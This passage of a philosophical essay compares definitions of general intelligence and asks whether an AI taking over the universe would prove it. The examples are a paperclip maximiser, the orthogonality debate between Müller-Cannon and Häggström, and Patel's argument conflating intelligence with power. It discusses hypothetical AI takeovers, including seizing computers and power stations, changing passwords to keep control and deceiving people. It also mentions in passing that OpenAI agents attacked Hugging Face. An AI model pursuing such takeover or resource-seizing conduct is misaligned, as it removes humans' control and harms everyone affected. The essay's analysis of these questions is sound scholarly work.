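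Chess programmers already measure how playing strength depends on thinking time. Silver and colleagues, for example, compared AlphaZero with Stockfish at different thinking times. The resulting curves distinguish a better program from a bigger computer. They would also settle part of the argument about takeovers. If a program seizes hardware and then plays exactly as well as its old curve predicted, it has become more powerful, but its chess algorithm has not improved.

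In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky conceded that dividing output by input was "a very naive method". If one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, the ratios are equal, but the second mind may well be much better designed. He thought production functions had the same problem, because a rate of increase also divides an output by an input. They also require measuring inputs and outputs in common units. Market prices make this possible for a factory, but two copies of an idea or design, unlike two batches of steel, are worth about as much as one. He also wanted to measure the intelligence of an entire economy, and then its prices can't be taken as given.

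He ended up with the more modest view that we may have to accept a *partial ordering*, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources, and many pairs can't be ranked. The chess engine and the generalist can't be ranked, since each beats the other at something on the same computer. Bennett's own definition also gives a partial ordering, since it counts one system as more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can and some others.

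Hanson made the stronger case on division, as Yudkowsky more or less admitted. Hanson's first question is harder to answer. A partial ordering compares minds that hold equal resources, so it can separate intelligence from wealth at the start of a contest. Once one mind has seized the other's computers, their resources are no longer equal, and the ordering can't be used to judge which is now more intelligent.

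### Choosing the goals and the environments

Goertzel's version lets the examiner choose what matters. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, starts from Legg and Hutter's formula but separates goals from environments and gives each its own weights. An agent's *pragmatic general intelligence* is

Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ(g, μ, T) × V(π, μ, g, T)

Here ν(μ) is the weight of environment μ, and γ(g, μ) is the weight of goal g in that environment. V is how well the agent is expected to achieve the goal over a period T, and τ is 1 if T is a sensible period for judging the goal and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over all environments, goals and periods.

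Suppose the goals are winning at chess, making paperclips and cooking dinner, each with a weight of 1/3. The chess engine and the paperclip maximiser each score 1/3, and the generalist scores 1/2. If we raise the weight of chess to 0.6, the engine scores 0.6 and comes first. If we put all the weight on paperclips, the maximiser scores 1. Goertzel explicitly defines the score relative to the chosen weights. MIRI suggested weights that reflect our own concerns, such as whether an AI can achieve its goals in our solar system rather than inside a black hole.

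Separating goals from environments is more useful here than the score itself. Goertzel defines *intellectual breadth* as the entropy of the contexts in which an agent is competent, which measures how evenly its competence is spread. An agent competent in only one context, such as a chess engine, has a breadth of zero, while an agent equally competent in three has a breadth of log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. The paperclip maximiser also has a breadth of zero if we vary its goal and keep it in one factory. But if we fix its goal as paperclips and vary the environment between a factory, a forest and an asteroid, its breadth is about 1.6 bits. In the terms used earlier, it is narrow in goal and broad in competence, and Goertzel's formula can express both.

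Breadth doesn't measure how good the agent is, since an agent that does equally badly in all three places also has 1.6 bits. Goertzel therefore treats breadth and ability as largely independent, and he doubts that any single number captures intelligence. He also gives a version of Π that divides by the computing resources used, which raises the same question about seized computers as MIRI's ratio does.

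### Learning new skills

Every definition so far would rate an agent on how well it performs. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that this confuses intelligence with its products. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of the tasks. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned, and we can infer that they could learn other things. The inference fails for a program, because the intelligence that produced its skill may have belonged to its programmers. In Chollet's view, the only skill that demonstrates intelligence is the skill of acquiring skills across a broad range of tasks.

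"On the Measure of Intelligence" defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A finished chess engine can't acquire any, so it has no intelligence by this definition. AlphaZero's training process did learn, but inefficiently. It played 44 million games, while a person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000.

Minsky's machine scores even lower. Chollet holds that a program that plays noughts and crosses by running through every possibility doesn't generalise at all, because no situation is new to it. A machine that filled the universe with computers to play perfect chess by exhaustive search wouldn't generalise in its play either. Any intelligence it had would lie in how it learned to build the computers.

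The paperclip maximiser's score depends on how it acquired its skills. If it started with no experience of mining, chemistry or diplomacy and mastered each within days, it would score extremely high. If its makers had installed those skills in advance, it would score low, though it might be just as dangerous while those skills sufficed. The modest generalist's score is also undetermined, because "half as well as possible at everything" describes what it can do, not how it learned.

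Chollet's idea led to a series of tests called ARC-AGI. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a system has to work out unfamiliar game-like environments, and its score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people. The designers considered how much data, time, computing power and risk a system needs, and chose to represent them all by the number of moves. A program that took over ten thousand extra processors would therefore score lower under MIRI's ratio, but on this measure the processors would not lower its score and may help it think of a better move.

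According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), some systems beat the first version of ARC-AGI by using more computing power, and the second version was a sharper test against such systems. The paper also warns that a definition tied this closely to one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles.

### Matching an educated adult

The remaining definition takes people as its standard. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". (Omohundro is one of the co-authors.) They divide cognition into ten abilities, following a leading theory of human intelligence, and each contributes up to 10% of the score:

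- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving them accurately
- vision
- hearing
- speed

In October 2025, "A Definition of AGI" gave GPT-4 a score of 27% and GPT-5 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new memories.

A chess engine would score about 0%, because chess isn't on the list of abilities and the engine couldn't read the questions. A generalist with half marks in every ability would score 50%. The paperclip maximiser could reach 100% but no more, since the scale stops at the level of an educated adult. It would then score the same as a well-read human even while dismantling the planet. If it lacked hearing, which has little to do with making paperclips, it would score 90% and not count as generally intelligent.

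*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging the ten abilities in this way, because strength in one can hide a severe weakness in another. It replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages that penalise gaps to different degrees. One is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. With nine perfect scores and a zero for hearing, the ordinary average is 90% and the geometric mean is zero. A penalty that severe makes sense for faculties that depend on each other, as memory and reasoning do, but it seems perverse to apply it to a deaf machine that could convert the Earth into paperclips.

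These tests also work only if the candidate cooperates, and a paperclip maximiser might decline to identify a tune, just as it ignored the rewards in Legg and Hutter's environments. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, definitions of this type leave open whether a system must set goals of its own or only do tasks on request. If doing tasks on request is enough, a machine could be fully intelligent without ever starting anything itself, including a takeover.

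### What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

People sometimes cite the *no-free-lunch theorems* as proof that general intelligence is impossible in principle. Roughly, by these theorems, no search or learning method does better on average than any other if every possible problem counts equally.

For example, a predictor has seen the digits 0, 0, 0 and must guess the next one. If we count the two possible worlds, 0000 and 0001, equally, a predictor that expects the pattern to continue does no better on average than one that expects it to break. Longer sequences don't help, because for every world in which past experience is a good guide there is another in which it misleads.

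The theorems do rule out an agent that is better than others whatever the world is like. They are also why all these definitions need weights or a chosen list of tasks. If Legg and Hutter had been able to weight every environment equally, the chess engine, the generalist and a random number generator would have tied.

The theorems don't rule out an agent that outperforms people at everything anyone could attempt in this universe, which is full of regularities that a learner can exploit. Chollet likewise distinguishes any task that could practically arise in our universe from "any task at all", the assumption behind the theorems. He doesn't consider even the more limited universality a sensible aim for AI, and takes the range of human experience as his standard. The theorems also don't imply that a specialist must beat a generalist on real problems, since they concern an average over problems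 that are nearly all pure noise.

Yudkowsky argued that optimisation is also futile if an agent's preferences are completely disordered, even when its world is orderly. Gallow's imaginary agent Sia comes close to that condition, because the numbers she assigns to different worlds are unrelated. A paperclip maximiser is nearly the opposite extreme. It operates in a lawful universe and ranks outcomes by a simple count, so the no-free-lunch theorems are no obstacle to it.

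### The verdicts compared

The chess engine does badly on any test that covers more than chess. The paperclip maximiser's results vary far more, depending mostly on whose goals the test uses and how the test treats resources.

| Definition | Chess engine | Modest generalist | Paperclip maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Very low | Half the possible reward | Very low if it ignores the rewards, near the top if it collects them |
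| Optimisation power | High on the board, none elsewhere | Depends on its goals | Enormous by its own ranking |
| Efficient cross-domain optimisation | Fails on domains | Moderate | High, but may fall as it seizes more unless only starting resources count |
| Pragmatic general intelligence | High only if chess has most of the weight | One half, whatever the weights | High only if paperclips have most of the weight |
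| Intellectual breadth | Zero | High | Zero across goals, high across environments |
| Efficiency in acquiring skills | None once finished | Depends on how it learned | High if it learned its skills quickly, low if its makers installed them |
| Ten human abilities | About 0% | 50% | Up to 100%, if it agrees to take the tests |

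## Is taking over the universe a mark of general intelligence?

How intelligent the paperclip maximiser is depends on the definition used, but its takeover of the universe would be obvious without any formal measure. Success on that scale may seem to prove general intelligence by itself.

Calling a takeover of the universe a mark of general intelligence could mean three things. A takeover might be *sufficient*, so that anything that manages one must be generally intelligent. It might be *necessary*, so that anything that can't manage one isn't generally intelligent. Or it might only be good *evidence*, as a fever is good evidence of an infection although people sometimes have one without the other.

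### Does a takeover prove general intelligence?

The argument that taking over the universe is sufficient for general intelligence is that opponents would exploit any weakness. Suppose a program is superb at breaking into computers but can't persuade anybody. Its opponents would avoid fighting it over software if they could, and would turn to engineers, courts and newspapers, where it is weak. To win anyway, the program would have to cope there too. So anything that beats all opponents must match them in every domain that matters.

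Taking over the universe is a demanding standard for general intelligence. Suppose a program would win 99% of contests over software, 60% of contests over the electricity supply, and 5% of contests over public opinion. If its opponents can choose the type of contest, they will choose public opinion, and the program's chance of taking over will be 5% even if it gets better at software.

The argument holds only if the opponents notice the threat in time, find the weakness, and can move the contest there. Mindless replicators can win if the opponents are too slow. Cyanobacteria changed the whole planet without foresight, but the microbes they poisoned had no wishes to override. Suppose instead that an engineer built a tiny machine that could copy itself from rock and sunlight, and it spread across the Earth, and later to other planets, faster than anyone could destroy it. It would hold the planet's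 resources against everyone's wishes with no more intelligence than a mould. Chollet would attribute the intelligence to the engineer. The scenario is logically possible, so a takeover isn't logically sufficient for general intelligence.

Luck can also produce a winner. If 1,024 people enter a coin-tossing knockout tournament, one of them will win ten rounds in a row without any skill. Similarly, if a thousand equally able programs competed for the world's computers, the winner might have nothing the others lacked. Its victory would still show that programs of that type can beat people, so luck weakens conclusions about the individual program much more than conclusions about the type.

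A strong starting position has a similar effect. Suppose the owners of the world's power stations had already given control of them to one program. If the owners asked for control back, the program might keep it just by changing the passwords, even if it could never have taken control itself. The owners couldn't easily move the contest to another domain, because their telephones, computers and water pumps would run on electricity the program controlled.

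The argument from opponents therefore works best for a program that starts with little and faces people who are alert and can change their methods. Even then, it covers only the domains that the opponents can use. Richard Ngo made this point by imagining someone watching evolution and asking whether the first animals to take over the world would be able to solve the Riemann hypothesis. He thought they wouldn't, because human intelligence, though general, is better suited to building civilisations than to mathematics. A reader objected that people could solve it but hadn't yet. Ngo agreed, and changed "be able to solve" to "have already solved".

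The proof of November 2026 doesn't settle whether the reader was right, since people had Claude's help. But the corrected remark still limits the argument. Humans dominated most of the Earth's land long before anybody could have understood Riemann's conjecture, so a takeover doesn't require advanced mathematics. A machine that took over the universe would presumably need to know a lot of physics and engineering, but we couldn't infer that it could write a good novel.

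### Could a general intelligence leave the universe alone?

Taking over the universe is not necessary for general intelligence, because people are the standard example of general intelligence and none of them has taken over even the Earth. Requiring only the ability to take over, given hands, time and a reason to try, would still exclude every individual person.

The requirement is more plausible for superintelligence. Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that outperforms people in practically every field, which presumably includes strategy and engineering. But a superintelligence would still fail to take over the universe if a stronger civilisation had reached the other galaxies first, and we wouldn't call it less intelligent for that.

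A capable mind may also have no wish to dominate. Extra resources help with many goals, but a machine that only wants to prove one theorem has no use for more once the proof is finished. Ngo hoped that AI systems able to do groundbreaking science would be comparatively bad at taking over the world. He argued that evolution selected people heavily for pursuing their own ends, so it should be possible to build a system that beats them at many intellectual tasks while being much less of an agent. He conceded that this would stop being reassuring at some point, because a sufficiently general system could take over easily even if it was better at something else. His argument is that the ability to do groundbreaking science could come before the ability to take over, but it leaves open how long before.

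Some systems might have no goals of their own. In a 2008 discussion of Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence, a commenter imagined a machine that spent time with a user, worked out the user's goals and recommended a nearly ideal course of action. The machine wouldn't be steering the future towards anything it preferred, but the commenter thought it would still be intelligent. That seems right, since a doctor doesn't become less intelligent when a patient ignores her advice.

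The same commenter asked whether Deep Blue would stop being intelligent at chess if nobody moved the pieces for it, or if it couldn't signal its moves in a way people understood. Someone replied by asking how you would then tell Deep Blue from a heavy metal box. Another reader joked that a tree near their home was an excellent chess player but had no way to communicate.

The joke is a good argument against crediting things with abilities that nothing could ever reveal. But an engineer could read Deep Blue's chosen moves from its memory or attach a screen, and would get strong chess, whereas attaching a screen to a tree would produce no chess at all. Cutting off a system's outputs removes our easiest evidence of its ability without changing the ability itself.

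Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, takes a conflicting view. He treats intelligence as a judgement about how a system handles particular situations, and denies that it is a capacity the system has whatever its circumstances. A sealed Deep Blue has no situation to handle, so on this view there is nothing to judge. The view is a useful warning against ranking minds in the abstract, but it fits ordinary usage badly, because we say that a sleeping mathematician is good at mathematics.

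### Is intelligence the same as power?

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether Donald Trump would then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepted that he had more or less defined intelligence as power, and wrote that by this definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

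If intelligence is defined more narrowly, for example as skill with abstract concepts, then the most powerful people don't have the most of it. Patel thinks this is because power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to make many people work with you. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate, and it gives him authority. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy have misled us because their designers made them to reward strategic reasoning.

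He is right that achievements are a poor measure of intelligence, but his definition doesn't quite put Stalin first. If we count only how fully people achieve their own goals, a contented gardener who wants a good garden may beat a dictator who wants the whole world. If we count ability across a wide range of circumstances, we need to know how Stalin would have done as a medieval peasant or a castaway, without a revolutionary party to rise through. Stalin might have done well, but his career shows only what he achieved from one starting point.

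The confusion Patel describes does occur in the literature on AI risk. Thorstad notes that one of the leading theorems about power-seeking treats power as an agent's ability to achieve a range of goals, which is very close to Patel's definition of intelligence. The two concepts are easier to distinguish in their mathematical definitions than in their verbal ones. Turner's POWER is a property of a position, regardless of who occupies it, while Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence is a property of the agent. An unintelligent person who inherits an empire therefore has a position with high POWER but still has low universal intelligence.

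The Swedish army's test scores suggest that intelligence helps people to gain power but is far from the only thing that does. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, give these averages on a scale from 1 to 9:

| Occupation (men only) | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 |
| Heads of companies with at least 250 employees | 6.7 |
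| Economists | 7.0 |
| Doctors | 7.4 |

The members of parliament scored below the doctors, as Patel would expect, but about 0.7 standard deviations above the average man, which would put a typical member ahead of roughly three-quarters of Swedish men. Swedish politicians also outscored their own brothers, so family background can't explain the whole difference. One reader of Patel asked whether somebody with an IQ of 70 could become president. Intelligence may matter a lot up to some level and much less above it, at least in contests between people.

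Patel draws a second lesson from groups. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain had many people like him, which helped it build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, rather than one AI to outthink everyone.

Readers replied that the difference between an individual and a group may disappear for AI. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where Patel's essay was reposted, one reader said that a brilliant physicist may be hopeless at politics, while Trump may not see what physics could do with the labour he commands. People have to cooperate to combine such abilities, but a single AI might have both, and thousands of copies of it could work together. Another reader added that copies can share memories and that AI systems can communicate more easily with each other than with people.

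This reply is strong where power depends on skills. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had already shown that copies will pool their efforts without being told to. The reply is weaker where power depends on authority, which copying doesn't multiply. A thousand copies of a brilliant adviser still can't sign a law, so they would have to win people's trust, deceive people or do without them, and each of these takes abilities beyond a physicist's.

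The reply also changes what a takeover would be evidence of. If we count thousands of cooperating copies as one mind, then to be consistent we should probably count Britain as one too. Its empire would then be evidence about the intelligence of Britain as a whole, but little evidence about the intelligence of any particular Briton.

### The orthogonality thesis

A takeover to make paperclips raises a further difficulty, because some philosophers think a truly general intelligence would not want so many paperclips. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, by contrast, is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any goal. The exceptions are paradoxical cases, such as a brilliant agent that wants above all to be stupid.

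The orthogonality thesis is fairly modest. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, high capability doesn't guarantee that a system will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. This doesn't imply that harmful goals are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that writers defend the claim that such goals are possible and then rely on a stronger one, which exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. This criticism is fair, because an outcome can be possible but very unlikely, like a shuffled pack of cards coming out in perfect order.

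*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence from values. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. The paper concludes that paperclip scenarios are highly unrealistic. The argument plausibly explains why animals don't devote themselves to goals like making paperclips, but it applies much less to machines, whose makers can reward them for things unrelated to survival.

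### Müller and Cannon on two kinds of intelligence

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept a version of the thesis but deny that it supports the usual argument for existential risk. They reconstruct that argument with two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

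They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. A machine needs *general intelligence*, an ability like ours but greater, to escape human control. The second premise is true of *instrumental intelligence*, skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. If the word has two meanings, the premises don't combine into a valid argument.

Müller and Cannon use chess to explain the difference. A chess program optimises its play inside a fixed *frame*, the set of things that count as relevant. A person can step outside the frame. For example, an adult playing a small child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy the game, and let the child win. In another example, a foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while a general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may give up a battle to win the war.

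A chess program that considers seizing power stations is already reasoning about things beyond the board. Müller and Cannon ask why it would stop there. If it can see that electricity is relevant to winning, it should also be able to ask whether winning justifies seizing the power stations. Their example is an imaginary Go program, AlphaGo+++. In the usual stories, such a program can think that it should rob a bank to bribe its opponent, or kill everyone to improve its chances, but apparently can't think that some things are more important than winning at Go. They call the line between these thoughts arbitrary.

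If they are right, a single-minded takeover would be evidence against general intelligence. A machine that turned the universe into paperclips would have shown that it could widen its frame enough to take over the universe but couldn't question its own goal.

Müller and Cannon are right that a takeover requires a wide frame, and that a program like AlphaZero doesn't have one. Their list of thoughts that a merely instrumental intelligence couldn't have is less convincing. It includes the thought that world domination would involve suppressing others, and so perhaps suffering and violated rights. A competent conqueror would need to know this, because people who are suffering tend to fight back. The list also includes the thought that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones, which would help almost any planner. A merely instrumental intelligence would therefore have reasons to think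 many of these thoughts, though they might not change its goals.

### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. Every aspect of intelligence he could think of would serve some goal. A superintelligent paperclip maximiser would be able to reflect on its goal, and sometimes would. But to decide whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, it would need a standard of comparison, and its standard is the number of paperclips. By that standard it would usually keep its goal, for the same reason as Omohundro's chess robot.

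A paperclip maximiser would change its goal in special cases. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that captures the maximiser and demands that it adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, the stronger AI will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. If the maximiser agrees, the stronger AI will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of a Swedish mountain. The maximiser agrees because that leads to more paperclips.

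Häggström answers the charge of an arbitrary line by distinguishing two senses in which a thought can be accessible to an AI. The AI may be able to *consider* a claim, or to *conclude that the claim is true*. A superintelligent machine could consider anything that people can, but greater intelligence makes it harder to conclude that the Moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. If "negative utility" means fewer games won, then "killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal" is also false for the Go program. If it means more suffering, the program can conclude that the claim is true and carry on, because reducing suffering is not one of its goals.

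The reply would fail, as Häggström acknowledges, if three philosophical claims were all true:

- There is an objectively true morality.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is.
- Any such agent that knows it will act on it.

Häggström calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. Someone who gave each of its three claims a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the combination 12.5%. He is sceptical of it but doesn't rule it out. He also admits that part of his defence is circular. When a biologist asked why the maximiser couldn't discover a worthier goal, Häggström answered that its goal would then never have been to maximise paperclips. That answer assumes that a highly intelligent agent can have a fixed final goal, which the biologist doubted.

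Müller and Cannon also presented their paper to readers of the forum LessWrong, in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* One reader asked them to imagine learning that everyone around them was an unconscious simulation, while the real human race sat in secret prisons. If White wins a certain game of Go, the prisoners go free, and if Black wins, they are tortured forever. An ordinary, decent person who believed this would bribe Black, seek power over Black, and deny that anything was more important than the game. This illustrates Häggström's point well, because the person can think all the usual moral thoughts and still behave like AlphaGo+++.

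Another reader offered a computable version of AIXI as an example of a superintelligent agent with a stable narrow goal. The reply was that AIXI can't reason about its goals, so it doesn't show that a system can do so and keep them. That is true, but AIXI does better than any person across an enormous range of environments. Anyone who denies that it is generally intelligent has to make the ability to question goals part of the definition, and then the conclusion follows from the definition rather than from any fact about capable machines.

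Häggström has the stronger argument on whether a general intelligence *could* take over the universe for a trivial purpose. Müller and Cannon's doubts are more convincing against the claim that capable machines probably *would*. People revise their goals, and so might systems trained on human writing, whose motives don't come from an explicit formula. Even then, reflection might lead them to different goals. One LessWrong reader imagined an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who both became more intelligent but stayed loyal to their own countries, because they hadn't chosen their loyalties by argument.

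### Strange intelligence

So far the argument has treated general intelligence as something a machine either has or lacks. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) think this is a mistake. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and say it becomes more general as the range of goals and environments widens. There are enormous numbers of both and no correct way to weight them, so any single score is arbitrary, because another equally plausible weighting will give the same system a very different one.

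Chilson and Schwitzgebel also deny that there is a sharp break between narrow and general systems. A chess program can't find its way to city hall, but people also have limits, such as being unable to function at the bottom of the sea or detect electric fields in water. They call AI a *strange intelligence* because it combines abilities and failures in patterns unfamiliar to us. For example, an image classifier may perform very well on most pictures but confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. They argue that such a mistake doesn't by itself show a lack of general intelligence, any more than optical illusions show that people lack it.

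No neutral formula will turn a profile of abilities into one number. A partial ordering like Yudkowsky's or Bennett's is still possible, but it can't rank two systems when each is better than the other at something. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect this to remain true of machines and people as long as their architectures differ.

The argument from opponents is harder to apply if a machine's abilities are uneven. A machine might take over despite being much worse than people at many tasks, provided that nobody could exploit those weaknesses. But strange mistakes do more harm in a contest than in an examination. A security system that recognises 99.9% of intruders would do very well in an examination, but if its opponents discover that it never recognises a person carrying a strawberry, they can all get past it by carrying one. If a machine held the world's computers for decades against people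 looking for such gaps, that would show it had few gaps they could exploit, or that it could close them quickly.

### How much would a takeover tell an observer?

How strong the evidence is depends on how much more often systems with general intelligence would succeed than systems without it. Imagine 1,000 AI systems, 100 of which are general enough to meet some agreed standard. Suppose first that each starts with a single computer and faces alert opponents, and then that each starts with control of the power stations. The success rates are invented:

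| Starting position | Success rate if general | Success rate if not | Share of successful systems that are general |
|---|---|---|---|
| One computer, alert opponents | 10% | 0.1% | 92% |
| Control of the power stations | 50% | 25% | 18% |

In the first case, ten general systems and about one other succeed, so a takeover raises the chance that a system is general from 10% to 92%. In the second, 50 general systems and 225 others succeed, and the chance rises only to 18%. The strength of this evidence therefore depends mostly on the opposition the system overcame and the resources it began with. How much it ended up holding matters less, particularly if the rest of the universe is empty and nobody is left to resist.

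A system's failure to take over is very weak evidence that it is not general. On the figures for one computer, 90 of the 100 general systems also fail, so a failure lowers the chance that a system is general only from 10% to about 9.1%.

We can't estimate the real rates, because the only possible example of a general intelligence taking over a planet is our own species. Klotz sets out the case that intelligence explains human dominance. The human population grew from perhaps a few hundred thousand 70,000 years ago to more than eight billion, and people settled in deserts, tundra and rainforest by inventing what they needed to live there. Bird species with relatively large brains also have lower death rates, which gives the case some support from other animals.

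Klotz then argues that we choose measures of success that favour us, such as technology and control of the environment, and conclude from them that our distinctive trait is the key to success. He proposes judging species by how long they last. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and cyanobacteria have lasted billions. He adds that intelligence may be the only survival strategy that creates existential threats to the species using it.

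His warning about circularity is useful, but his comparison favours his side. Horseshoe crabs and cyanobacteria are groups of many species, while *Homo sapiens* is one. He also picks some of the longest-lived groups on Earth and leaves out the many lineages that died out without having general intelligence. Endurance does matter, because a takeover has to last, and humans have controlled the planet for only a short time.

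Human dominance may also be better evidence of stored knowledge and cooperation than of individual intelligence. Barak and Edelman point out that the scientific revolution enormously expanded what humans could do, even though their brains were much the same as those of hunter-gatherers. People 50,000 years ago were about as intelligent as we are, but they lived in small groups and controlled very little.
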